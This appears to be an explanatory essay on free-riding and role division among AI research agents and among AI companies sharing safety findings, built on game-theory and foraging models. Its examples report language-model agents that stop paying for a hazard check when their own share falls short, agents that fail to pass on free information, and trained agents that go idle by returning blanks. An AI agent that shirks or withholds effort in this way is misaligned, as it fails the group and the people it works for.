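# Free-riding and division of roles in shared AI research and the sharing of safety findings

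## What producers and free-riders are

Free-riding means using something that others produce while contributing little or nothing towards it. People can free-ride on street lighting and national defence, for example. Research has the same problem because a discovery can take a great deal of work to make and very little to reuse. The problem now arises both among AI agents that do research and among the companies that build them. A producer is an agent or company that puts resources into searching for findings others can use. A free-rider uses the findings of others and searches less than it would alone, or less than the group needs.

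*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) gives a simple example with AI agents. Ten language-model agents play 100 rounds, all choosing from the same 25 options, whose average payoffs they do not know. In each round, an agent may look at one peer's last choice and what it earned before choosing an option itself. Looking, reasoning and choosing all draw on one allowance of 4,096 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. Each agent receives only the rewards from its own choices. An agent that tries an unfamiliar option risks a bad round, but if the option turns out well, the other nine can copy it after looking at what that agent chose and earned.

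Suppose five AI companies discover that the same style of prompt gets round their models' safety training. Any one of them could pay a team for six months to work out the cause and a remedy. If it publishes the results, the other four can copy the remedy in days. The remedy is a safety finding, meaning a result about a risk in AI systems or a way to reduce it. Safety findings include vulnerabilities, failed tests and training methods.

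Agents and companies have to divide their resources between exploration, which is trying things whose value they do not know, and exploitation, which is using the best thing found so far. (Making this choice repeatedly is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine.) In a group, one member can exploit what another found by exploring.

A finding can be reused this way because it is nonrival, so one company's use of a remedy doesn't reduce what is left for others. A public good is both nonrival and nonexcludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it at reasonable cost. Findings become nonexcludable only once they are published. Until a company publishes its remedy, the remedy is closer to what economists call a club good, such as a theatre performance, which any number of people can enjoy but only with a ticket. The ten agents can't exclude anyone, since any peer can see their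 last choice. They therefore decide only whether to search, while companies also decide whether to share what they find.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that produce the incentive not to contribute: what each member receives depends mainly on how much the others contribute, members are likely to lose more than they gain by contributing, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. Some members may then produce the good while others free-ride, or nobody may produce it, so that the free-rider problem exists even though there is nothing to free-ride on. The second outcome is easy to miss, because when no company seems to be relying on the others' work on a shared failure, the reason may be either that all of them are contributing or that all of them are waiting for someone else to do the work.

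### The public goods game

The standard model is a game that economists also play with people in laboratories. Six players get 10 units each. Without seeing the others' choices, each decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all six, whatever they gave. A player who gives *g*, when the whole group gives *G*, ends with

10 − *g* + (2/6) × *G*.

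For each unit a player gives, all six players, including the giver, receive one third of a unit. The group turns 1 unit into 2, but most of that goes to the other players.

| Other players who give all 10 | Payoff from giving 10 | Payoff from keeping 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 13.33 | 20.00 |
| 5 | 20.00 | 26.67 |

In every row, a player earns 6.67 more by keeping the money than by giving it. So nobody gives, and all six players end with 10, although each would have had 20 if everyone had given everything. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. The result holds for any multiplier between 1 and 6. Above 6, each unit given would return more than one unit to the giver, so there would be no dilemma.

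The incentive to contribute is weaker in larger groups. With sixty players and the same doubling, a player gets back only a thirtieth of each unit they contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) developed the point systematically. Although the equilibrium is to contribute nothing, people usually contribute something, at least when the game lasts one round. Repetition changes the incentives. How close language-model agents come to the equilibrium is a question for experiments.

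This game is a poor model of research because the return on a unit is a third whatever the others do, so their effort doesn't affect whether one's own is worthwhile. In search, it usually does. Efforts are strategic substitutes when more effort by others lowers the return on one's own, and strategic complements when it raises that return.

The five companies give an example of substitutes. Suppose a diagnosis of the failure is worth 4 to each company and costs 3. A company that expects nobody else to study the failure gains 1 by doing it alone. If another company is already studying it, paying for a second identical diagnosis gains nothing. One company studying while four wait is therefore a Nash equilibrium, unlike the equilibrium in which nobody contributes to the pot. The waiting is harmless so far because the companies need only one copy of the diagnosis. It becomes harmful if a follow-up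 study from another angle would add 1 to the value each company gets, again at a cost of 3. That study would be worth 5 to the five companies together but only 1 to the company that pays for it, so no company runs it.

A toy case from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates complements. Three agents each hold one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the question is whether the three add up to an odd number. Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help, but knowing all three gives the answer. Safety work has similar cases, such as when several companies each hold the logs of one part of an attack. In these cases a member holds back because it expects the others to, and expecting everyone to contribute can be enough to make everyone contribute.

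The discussion so far has assumed that the players know the situation. Often one party knows something that another does not, which is called an information asymmetry. A company may not know whether a rival has begun a study of the failure, or finished one and found nothing. When the companies' studies are substitutes, that ignorance alone can lead to two studies or none.

### Private payoffs and shared objectives

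Free-riding in the strict sense requires private payoffs, meaning that a member that holds back effort keeps what it saves. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns the economist Bengt Holmström's version of this condition into a game for language models. Free-riding arises when a member's effort would add more to the group's output than the member gives up by making it, but the member's own share of that addition is smaller than what it gives up.

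In Malenfant's game, an agent can take a small reward of its own or pay to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's task. In the controlled version with two agents, uncovering the hazard brings the pair 1.00. When the fee is 0.10, the agent pays that and gives up a reward of 0.35, so helping costs it 0.45 but leaves the pair better off. The agent loses 0.05 by helping if it receives 40% of the gain, and comes out 0.05 ahead if it receives 50%. Malenfant varied this share and kept the pair's total fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, never paid when its share fell just short of covering the cost and always paid when the share just exceeded it. Since only the private share had changed, this is free-riding in the strict sense. Free-riding isn't inevitable, since Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying was a private loss, and tests showed that it understood the payoffs.

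Many groups of agents have no private payoffs of this kind, because a single developer runs them and scores them all on one common result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "miscoordination" for failures among agents with the same goal and "conflict" for failures among agents with different goals. Agents have the same goal in this sense only if they rank every outcome identically. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have opposed interests, even though their goals are symmetric. Five companies that all want safe AI would have the same goal only if none of them minded which one paid for it.

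A team with a shared objective can still look full of free-riders, most often because its members duplicate each other's work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Those two produced one agent's worth of findings, though neither saved itself any effort. Clearer task descriptions fixed the problem.

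Training can produce idle agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs in which one agent plans and the other works through the problem, with one reward for the final answer. During training, the second agent began to return blanks or copy out the plan more often. Zhang and colleagues traced much of this to a term in the training objective that divides by the number of turns. When a short and a long conversation earn the same reward, the short one usually gets the larger update, and conversations with an idle partner are short. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. Both agents run on the same model weights under different instructions, so it is hard to say whose interest the idleness could have served. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through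 Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, nevertheless lists such behaviour as "free-riding / lazy agent", a common label that can lead people to the wrong remedy.

Agents can also withhold information when they gain nothing by doing so. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information, told them to maximise the group's revenue and made sending a piece free. Groups running OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the attainable output. When software answered every request automatically, the same model reached 95%, so the agents could do the work but were failing to pass information on. This was not free-riding, because free-riding requires that contributors give up more than they get back, and these agents would have given up nothing by sending theirs.

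Convergence, the narrowing of a group's search onto the same few ideas, is harder to classify. In the 25-option game, groups of agents running the same model tried far fewer different options when they could see their peers than when they could not. Each agent keeps its own rewards in that game, so the agents may have been free-riding on others' exploration. In a team with a single score, the same narrowing could happen simply because everyone reads the same notes.

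The classification also depends on which parties one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, describes climate change as a free-rider problem among nations but probably not among individuals. Similarly, a company's research agents may share an objective and have no conflict among themselves while the company free-rides on its competitors.

### The equal-cost test

Members who never search may still contribute to the group. If one agent finds candidate remedies, another tests them and a third applies them, only the first searches, and the group may do better as a result. Counting who searches can't distinguish this division of labour from free-riding. Comparing the group's total output with that of the same members working alone with equal resources can help.

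Jha and colleagues take the average performance of a population whose members can observe one another and subtract that of the same population with observation switched off, with both using the same total number of tokens. The total includes the search behind a copied discovery, counted once for the discoverer, and the tokens each copier uses in looking. They treat output per token as a separate measure because a group can raise it just by ending its search early, when further search brings little. In one of their experiments, groups running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used a third fewer tokens on learning when they could see their peers. They had no clear advantage over loners when total token use was the same, so Jha and colleagues would call them more efficient but no more effective.

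Comparing groups with single agents at equal token use matters because groups use many more tokens. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of finding obscure information online. Its multi-agent system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation, but a single agent given the same number of tokens might have made much of that gain. Communication also adds overhead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) puts the coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, at 58% for agents working independently, 263% for a decentralised group, and 515% for the most elaborate arrangement tested.

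Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds a rule for the usual case, where the agents being compared don't use exactly the same resources. A group gets credit for cooperating only if it beats non-communicating agents that used at least as much. If non-communicating agents do as well with the same resources or fewer, the claimed gain doesn't hold. He applies the rule to results from Choi and colleagues, who had five agents debate their answers. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debating group 71.5%, and a majority vote among the five agents' first answers, given before they read each other's, 74.7%. The extra answers therefore improved accuracy, but the discussion reduced it by about three percentage points.

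A group can pass the test with a free-rider in it, and it can fail for reasons other than free-riding. In the six-player game, if five players give everything and one keeps his 10 units, the group ends with 110 units. Six players on their own would have had 60, so the group passes easily. Yet if the free-rider had also given his 10, the other five would have had 16.67 more units between them, and the group as a whole would have had 10 more. Passing shows that the members do better together than apart, but not that everyone contributes their share. A group that fails may have free-riders, or it may have duplicated its work or used up its budget on discussion. To show that free-riding caused the failure, one has to change the private share while keeping the total constant, as Malenfant did.

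Researchers can take both steps with agents, because they can rerun the agents from the start with the peers hidden. They can't rerun the AI industry with companies that never read each other's papers, so for companies the case has to rest on what each stands to gain from searching, publishing or waiting, and on models of how parties with those payoffs behave.

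## How a group divides into producers and free-riders

Birds that feed in flocks face a choice similar to that of the five companies. A bird can look for food itself, or it can watch the others and join one that finds some. In 1981 Barnard and Sibly modelled this choice as a game and applied it to captive house sparrows. They called the birds that search "producers" and the birds that join them "scroungers", which is the ecologists' word for free-riders. Scroungers do well when they are rare, because they have many finds to join and little competition at each. As they become more common, there are fewer finds and more birds crowd around each one. At some proportion of scroungers, both tactics yield the same amount of food.

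### The stable share of producers

Vickery and colleagues worked out in 1991 where that point lies. Toyokawa (2017), in *Scrounging by foragers can resolve the paradox of enrichment*, sets out the assumptions. A group has *G* members, and a share *q* of them are producers. Each find holds *F* units of food. The finder eats *a* units before anyone else arrives, so its finder's share, the part of a discovery's value that its producer gets before others can use it, is *a*/*F*. Then all the scroungers arrive and split the remaining *F* − *a* equally with the finder. The other producers get nothing from this find because they are busy searching, and scroungers never find anything themselves. Finds are rare enough that scroungers can reach every one. (*Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others' efforts on free riding* drops this last assumption and spreads the scroungers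 among several finds.)

There are (1 − *q*)*G* scroungers, so 1 + (1 − *q*)*G* birds divide what the finder leaves. In the time that each producer takes to make one find, a producer earns

*a* + (*F* − *a*) / (1 + (1 − *q*)*G*)

and a scrounger, which visits all *qG* finds, earns

*qG* × (*F* − *a*) / (1 + (1 − *q*)*G*).

Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives *aG* = *FqG* − *F*, and therefore

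*q* = *a*/*F* + 1/*G*.

Suppose a group has ten birds, each find is worth 20 units, and the finder keeps 5 of them for itself. The stable share of producers is the fraction the finder keeps (5/20) plus one divided by the group size (1/10), or 35%. That makes 3.5 producers and 6.5 scroungers on average. The finder and the 6.5 scroungers split the remaining 15 units of each find and get 2 each. A producer therefore earns 5 + 2 = 7, and a scrounger earns 2 from each of 3.5 finds, which is also 7. If all ten birds had searched, each would have earned 20.

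A flock can have 3.5 producers if some birds divide their time between the two tactics. If each bird has to choose one role, the flock settles at four producers and six scroungers. Each scrounger then earns 8.57 and each producer 7.14, but a producer that switched would leave three producers and earn 5.63 as a scrounger. So a producer may have no reason to switch even when the free-riders are doing better.

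Raising the finder's share increases both the number of producers and what everyone earns:

| Finder keeps, out of 20 | Stable share of producers | Payoff to every member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2 |
| 5 | 35% | 7 |
| 10 | 60% | 12 |
| 15 | 85% | 17 |
| 18 | 100% | 20 |

The payoff in the last column is always *a* + *F*/*G*. The second term shrinks as the group grows, and so does the proportion of producers. If the finder still keeps 5, a group of five has 45% producers and a group of a hundred has 26%. The proportion never falls below *a*/*F*, here 25%, so the number of producers keeps growing with the group. Without a finder's share, the formula gives one producer for any group size.

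*Enhanced Food Availability can Deteriorate Fitness through Excessive Scrounging* (2023) shows that more food can make everyone worse off if scroungers also find some food of their own. Its formulas are simplest with two birds and no finder's share. Suppose a producer finds 10 units and a scrounger finds 4. If both birds produce, each eats 10. A bird that switched to scrounging would get its own 4 plus half of the other's 10, which is 9, so both keep producing. Now suppose a producer finds 11 and a scrounger 6. If the other bird produces, scrounging yields 11.5 and producing yields 11. If the other bird scrounges, scrounging yields 6 and producing yields 5.5. Both birds therefore scrounge, and each eats 6 instead of the original 10. Better research tools could have the same effect if they mostly helped the members that search least.

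The evidence from real birds is mixed. In the model, scroungers do best when they are rare. But according to *A test of the producer-scrounger foraging game in captive flocks*, scroungers and producers among Barnard and Sibly's own sparrows ate equally well when scrounging was rare, and scroungers ate faster when it was common. Spice finches fit the model better, since they searched less and scrounged more when searching became harder.

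The formula also doesn't specify which members produce. A share of 35% could mean that every bird searches about a third of the time, or that a few birds always search. Only the second is role specialisation, a lasting division in which some members mostly search and others mostly reuse. Giraldeau, Hogan and Clinchy (1990) found no specialised producers or scroungers in flocks of two finch species. Those birds share the food at a find, and the paper suggested that groups in which scroungers take over the whole find may differ fundamentally. Consistent with this, individuals in a model in *Information use and resource competition* scrounged to the same degree when none of them could monopolise food. In the model in *Vultures acquire information on carcass location from scavenging eagles*, the species that wins contests over a carcass is more likely to scrounge, because it gets a large part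 of the carcass anyway and so gains less from a finder's share. Companies of unequal size may differ in a similar way.

### Rogers's paradox

Ideas, unlike food, are nonrival, meaning that one individual's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture*, Rogers (1988) modelled the copying of ideas in an imaginary species, the snerdwump, to test the common belief that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, then culture must make a population better off on average.

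A snerdwump chooses between two behaviours, and the environment determines which is right. In the example Rogers plotted, an animal starts with a fitness of 1, gains 1 from the right behaviour and loses 1 from the wrong one. Searchers always discover the right behaviour but lose 0.9 by searching, which leaves them with 1.1. Copiers avoid that loss and adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Between generations, the environment resets with probability *u* = 0.8. After a reset, both behaviours are equally likely to be right, so information from before the reset gives no advantage on average.

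The first copier in a population of searchers does well. Its information is one generation old and has a 20% chance of having escaped a reset, so its expected fitness is 1.2. As copiers become more common, more of them copy other copiers, whose information is older. If *p* is the share of copiers, a copier's fitness is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

This falls to 1.1 when 56% of the population copy. Beyond that point copiers do worse than searchers, so the share of copiers stays at 56%. Everyone then has a fitness of 1.1, the same as if nobody had ever copied. This result is called Rogers's paradox.

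A more stable environment doesn't help. If it resets with probability 0.1, the first copier has a fitness of 1.9, but copying then spreads until 99% of the population copy and everyone is back at 1.1. By the same formula, average fitness would be 1.54 if copying stopped at 75%. Each additional copier makes the information more out of date for later ones, but has no reason to take that into account.

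The group loses nothing in Rogers's model because snerdwumps who copy do not reduce what searchers earn, unlike in the flock of ten, whose members ended with 7 each when they could have had 20. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* reproduces the paradox in a bandit problem whose payoffs change over time, with agents that always search or always copy. Jha and colleagues relate their language-model agents' narrow exploration to the paradox.

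The standard reply is that Rogers's copiers are unrealistic because they never check whether what they copied works. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added an animal that copies first and searches only if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose, using Rogers's numbers, that every animal learns this way and can check a behaviour reliably without losing fitness. The copied behaviour is right 60% of the time, because the environment has either not reset (20%) or has reset to the same state (40%). The animal searches, and so loses 0.9 in fitness, only in the other 40% of cases. Its average fitness is 2 − 0.36 = 1.64, well above 1.1.

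Copying can also raise the average by giving the copier a better starting point. If an animal that began from a copied solution lost only 0.5 to searching instead of 0.9, every animal that did so would end with 1.5. *When does selection favor learning from the old* states more generally that culture raises a population's average fitness only if it makes individual learning more accurate or reduces the fitness lost to it. Adding age groups to Rogers's model does neither, so the paradox remains.

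These replies have limits. Enquist and colleagues found that their strategy can lose out when copying is very inaccurate, when the environment is highly variable or when copying takes much more effort than searching. Choosing carefully whom to copy isn't always enough either. In *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, the accuracy of the information in circulation reaches a ceiling, yet individuals still benefit from copying. For safety findings, the weak point may be checking. A company can quickly test a copied remedy against the attacks it knows about, but it is much harder to find out whether the remedy stops other attacks.

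### Who works when members see only their neighbours

Both models so far let free-riders draw on the whole group. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, studied groups in which members benefit only from their own work and that of their direct neighbours. A member's payoff is

*b*(own work + neighbours' work) − *c* × own work,

where *c* is the cost of a unit of work and the benefit *b* rises more and more slowly. At some total, *e*\*, another unit is worth exactly what it costs. Each member therefore does just enough to bring the total it can use up to *e*\*, and does nothing if its neighbours already provide that much.

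Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, form a ring in which each can use the work of the companies on either side, and *e*\* is 12 weeks of work. If every company does 4 weeks, each has 12 to use and none wants to change. If instead A and C do 12 weeks each and B and D do nothing, B and D have 24 weeks to use, and again no company wants to change. This second outcome is a specialised equilibrium, in which each member does either the full *e*\* or nothing. No two producers are neighbours, and every free-rider has a producer as a neighbour. Bramoullé and Kranton showed that every network has at least one such equilibrium.

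The companies in this example are identical, so the producers differ from the free-riders only in their places in the network. Nothing in the example determines whether A and C or B and D are the producers.

The equal division is unstable. If A does 3 weeks instead of 4, B and D each do 5 to make up the total. A and C now have 10 weeks from their neighbours and cut their own work to 2, so B and D raise theirs to 8. A and C then stop altogether, and B and D do 12 each. The specialised equilibrium recovers from the same one-week cut. If A and C are the producers and A drops to 11 weeks, B and D still have 23 weeks from their neighbours and do nothing, so A goes back to 12. Bramoullé and Kranton's condition for stability is that the equilibrium is specialised and every free-rider has at least two producers as neighbours.

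Meeting this condition can waste work, as in a star where three outer companies each connect only to a hub. If the hub does 12 weeks, everyone has 12 weeks to use and the outer companies don't need to do any. But this arrangement is unstable because each outer company depends on a single producer. If the hub slips to 11, all three do the missing week, so the hub gets 3 weeks from its neighbours and cuts its own work to 9. Each outer company then goes up to 3. The hub drops to 3 and the others rise to 9 each, after which the hub stops and the others do 12 each. This outcome is stable because the hub now has three producers around it. But the group does 36 weeks of work instead of 12, and only the hub has more to use than before. The extra 24 weeks are worth less to the hub than the effort they take, because each week beyond the twelfth is worth less than the effort of doing it.

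In some networks, no individual equilibrium is stable. Two companies that can use only each other's work can divide the 12 weeks in any way, and if one does a week less, the other does a week more and they stay at the new division. Bervoets and Faure showed that it is more useful to treat such connected equilibria as one set, and that every network has at least one stable set. For the two companies, the total of 12 weeks is stable, although the way they divide it can drift.

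Bramoullé and Kranton also found that specialisation can benefit society when the producers together have many neighbours, and that a new link can do harm. In an example that ignores stability, only the hubs of two separate stars work, for a total of 24 weeks. If the hubs gain access to each other's work, one of them can stop, and its three outer companies then have to do 12 weeks each. The total rises to 48 weeks, but only the hub that stopped has more work to use than before.

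Access often runs one way, as when only one of two companies publishes its research. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, extended the model to this case. The publisher has to do all the work because it can't use the other company's, and the other free-rides. With three companies in a circle, each able to use only the next one's work, there is no specialised equilibrium. If one works, the company that uses its work stops, which forces the third to start, and then the first has a reason to stop. In the only equilibrium, each does 6 weeks of work. Huang and colleagues also showed that making a one-way link mutual never removes a specialised equilibrium, though it can add new ones.

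A free-rider on one problem may be a producer on another. Kundu (2021) extended the model to several goods whose benefits add up, and each good can have its own set of specialists. In the ring, A and C could study how prompts bypass safety training while B and D studied how models leak private data. Two companies would look like free-riders on either problem alone, but each company would do 12 weeks of work and benefit from 24 weeks of its neighbours' work on the other problem.

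### Findings and food

Vickery's formula can't apply to research unchanged, because it depends on scroungers eating food that the finder would otherwise have had, whereas a producer of research can still use its finding after others have used it. A producer searches before others to get the rewards of being first, such as credit, priority over later claims and a period when only it has the finding. These rewards take the place of the finder's share in the formula.

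They work somewhat differently, however. In the earlier example, one of the five companies made the diagnosis, at a cost of 3, while the other four waited. Suppose the first company to finish now also wins a prize worth 10, and all who try are equally likely to win. With three companies searching, each expects 3.33 from the prize, which is more than the cost of 3. A fourth would lower the expected prize to 2.50, so it waits. The prize raises the number of producers from one to three, but the group still gets only one useful diagnosis, whereas in the flock every additional producer brought in more food. The extra searching is worthwhile if it makes success more likely or brings different findings, and wasteful if all three companies do the same study.

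The form of the reward also matters. A company can lengthen its lead by publishing later, but this delays the remedy for the other four. Credit can reward the finder without this delay. The closest model is in *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, where individuals gain from being listened to as well as from being well informed. Listeners do better when they hear a range of views, so they prefer original opinions, which gives people a reason to form their own. The model is about opinions, and it would apply to safety research only if other companies could tell who had found something first.

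Rogers's model needs less adjustment, since the ideas in it are already nonrival. Its main assumption is that information goes out of date, as safety findings often do when a company replaces the AI model they were about. In his formula, searchers make up 1% of the population when the environment resets with probability 0.1 and 44% when it resets with probability 0.8. A field whose AI models change quickly should therefore have more producers than one whose models change slowly, provided that searching is still worth the effort.

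For AI agents, the finder's share depends on the rules the developer sets. In the 25-option game, an agent that discovers a good option has it to itself for only one round out of 100. A developer could lengthen that lead, or reward an agent when others reuse its discovery. The second approach would encourage searching without delaying the copiers.

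## Joint search over time: who experiments first and who waits

In the models above, effort always produces something, whether food, the right behaviour or weeks of useful work, but a research team often doesn't know whether there is anything to find. It searches, becomes more doubtful as it finds nothing, and eventually gives up. If other teams are trying the same idea, it can also hold back and watch their progress. The group may then stop too early, or search very slowly because every team is waiting for the others.

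*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) models this situation as a bandit problem with many players, each of whom learns from what the others try. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) presents a simpler version with exact solutions, and most later work starts from it.

### The exponential bandit

Each of *N* players divides its time between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option pays *s* a year. The risky option is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. If it is bad, it never pays. If it is good, successes arrive at random at rate λ per year of work and bring in an average of *g* a year, which is more than *s*. Players discount future payoffs at rate *r*. The model is named after the exponential distribution, which describes how long a player waits for a success.

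All players see what the others try and the results. A success directly benefits only the player who has it, so the only spillover (the benefit to players who did not run the experiment) is information. A single success proves that the option is good, and everyone uses it from then on.

Suppose four companies each have one safety team. A team that applies proven methods produces improvements worth 1 a year to its company, so *s* = 1. A new training method may be better. If it works, a team that uses it succeeds about once a year, and each success is worth 3, so λ = 1 and *g* = 3. If it doesn't work, the team gets nothing. The companies initially put the chance that it works at 50%. They discount future payoffs at a rate of *r* = 1, so a payoff a year away counts for 37% of the same payoff today. The cutoffs below depend on *r* and λ only through their ratio, *m* = *r*/λ, which is 1 here.

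The longer the teams go without a success, the less likely it is that the method works. By Bayes' rule, *x* team-years without a success multiply the odds that it works by *e*^(−λ*x*). Even odds fall to 1 to 2 (a probability of 0.33) after 0.69 team-years, to 1 to 4 (0.20) after 1.39, and to 1 to 10 (0.09) after 2.30. Four teams working for about four months each without a success lower the odds as much as one team working for 1.39 years without one.

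At a belief *p*, the new method brings in *gp* a year on average. While *p* is above one third, that is more than the safe payoff of 1, so a company loses nothing by trying the method. Below one third, searching costs *s* − *gp* a year. In return, the company may have a success, which happens at a rate of λ*p* and raises its income from *s* to *g* from then on. The increase is worth (*g* − *s*)/*r* today. A company on its own should stop when the cost equals the expected gain:

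*s* − *gp* = *p*(*g* − *s*)/*m*.

Solving for *p* gives its belief cutoff, the probability of success below which it stops experimenting:

*p*₁ = *ms* / ((*m* + 1)(*g* − *s*) + *ms*).

If *N* companies cooperate, one success informs all of them, so the gain on the right-hand side is *N* times as large. Their cutoff is

*p*ₙ = *ms* / ((*m* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *ms*).

With the numbers above, a lone company stops searching when its belief falls to 1/(2 × 2 + 1) = 0.20. At that belief, a year of search costs 0.40 and brings an expected gain of 0.40. Four cooperating companies continue until the belief falls to 1/(5 × 2 + 1), or about 0.09. A year of search then costs 0.73, and the expected gain is only 0.18 for each company but 0.73 for the four together.

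The difference matters because a good method can go a long time without producing a success. If the method works, a lone company still has a 25% chance of seeing no success in 1.39 years and abandoning it, even though the method is three times as valuable as the work the company returns to. The cooperating companies put in 2.30 team-years before giving up, so they miss a good method only 10% of the time.

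### When everyone slows down

Companies that act separately cut back their search before the belief falls to 0.20, although each would search at full speed until then if it were alone. They also don't search down to 0.09. Suppose three of four companies are searching at full speed and the belief is just above 0.20. The fourth can return to proven methods, earn its 1 a year and still see whatever the other three find, so it waits. The others have the same reason to wait. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) describes the same difficulty when two players take turns choosing and all results are public. When only one more test is worth doing, the player whose turn it is may leave it to the other, who will run it a moment later.

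Keller and colleagues assumed that a player's choice depends only on the current belief, and economists call an equilibrium of this kind a Markov perfect equilibrium. There is only one in which all the companies behave alike. In it, once the belief has fallen far enough, the companies split their time between the two options in the proportion that leaves each of them indifferent between searching and not searching.

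One can work out that proportion from the indifference itself. If a company is indifferent, a year of search must be worth exactly what it costs, *s* − *gp*. The other *N* − 1 companies each spend a share *k* of their time searching, so in effect they provide it with (*N* − 1)*k* years of search per year. Let *W* be the company's expected payoff, expressed as a yearly amount. Its gain over the safe payoff, *W* − *s*, then equals the value of what the others provide, and so

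*k* = (*W* − *s*) / ((*N* − 1)(*s* − *gp*)).

As the belief approaches 0.20, the companies have less to gain from searching and each year of search costs more, so the share of time they spend on it shrinks towards zero. In the example, all four companies search full-time until the belief falls to 0.316. At 0.30 each spends 41% of its time on the search, and at 0.25 less than 5%. The belief keeps getting closer to 0.20 but never reaches it. The four companies take about three and a half years to bring the belief down to 0.22, whereas one company working alone would take 15 months.

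The companies do no more search in total than one would alone, however many take part. They are still better off than if they couldn't see each other's results. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) point out in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* that any player can ignore the rest and do as well as it would alone. In the example, each company expects the equivalent of 1.63 a year, compared with 1.56 alone and 1.72 with full cooperation. The benefit comes from dividing the cost of the search and from the early period when all four work at full speed.

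### Taking turns

The companies do better on average if they stop behaving alike. The simplest case has two companies, A and B, with the same payoffs as before. Both search until the belief falls to 0.297. B then searches alone for about a month while A goes back to proven methods. At 0.279 they swap, and A searches alone for about five months while B free-rides. At 0.20 A stops too. If they find nothing, the whole search lasts about eleven and a half months, whereas two companies that slow down together never completely stop searching.

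The swap is necessary. Between 0.279 and 0.20, B's entire gain over the safe payoff comes from A's search, so that gain measures the value to B of one company's search. At 0.279 the gain is 0.163, equal to the cost of searching. At higher beliefs the gain is larger and the cost is smaller, so B would search whether or not A did, and A can wait. Keller and colleagues showed that, for this reason, there is no equilibrium in which every player uses a simple cutoff, as a lone company would.

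Taking turns raises the average payoff from 1.604 to 1.618. B gets 1.635, while A, which has the long last shift, gets 1.601, slightly less than if both had slowed down together. The average rises because, near the end of the search, one company working full-time learns much faster than two that have almost stopped. The total amount of search stays the same because, with a limited number of swaps, one company has to search last, and it stops where a lone company would because it knows that nobody will follow it.

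If the companies divide the late shifts more evenly, they can search together for longer and the average payoff rises further, though in this example only from 1.618 to at most 1.619. The main reason to share the late shifts fairly would therefore be to persuade A to accept them. As in the ring of four companies, the model doesn't determine who takes which role, though each company would rather be B.

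Differences in ability might help players settle who experiments first and who waits. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) studied two players with different technologies for exploring the risky option. They found that one equilibrium always has the player with the worse technology following a simple cutoff rule. Here too, every Markov perfect equilibrium involves the same amount of search, and only the expected speed varies.

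Keller and colleagues did find a way for companies to keep searching past the lone company's cutoff, in which no company is the last to search. Below a certain belief, the companies take shorter and shorter shifts and swap infinitely often within a finite time. A company gives up little in each shift compared with what it expects to gain from the shifts still to come. If it skips its shift, the belief doesn't fall to the level at which the next company takes over, so it loses those later contributions. Four companies can get arbitrarily close to the efficient cutoff of 0.09 this way, but they get there too slowly because only one searches at a time. The result also depends on swapping roles infinitely often, which no real company could do. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021) note in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* that these equilibria have no counterpart if players can change their actions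 only at fixed intervals, however short.

### The encouragement effect

Other searchers can also give a company a reason to search more, which Bolton and Harris called the encouragement effect. In their model, the risky option pays a continuous, noisy income, so the shared belief moves up and down in small steps. If a company keeps searching after the others have stopped, its results may raise the belief enough that they start again. Their search then gives the company useful information, which it wants sooner because it is impatient.

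*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) gives two conditions for the encouragement effect. A company's search now must make others more likely to search later, and their later search must be valuable to that company. The basic exponential model fails the second condition. A company can bring the others back only by having a success, but one success proves that the method works, so the company has nothing left to learn from them.

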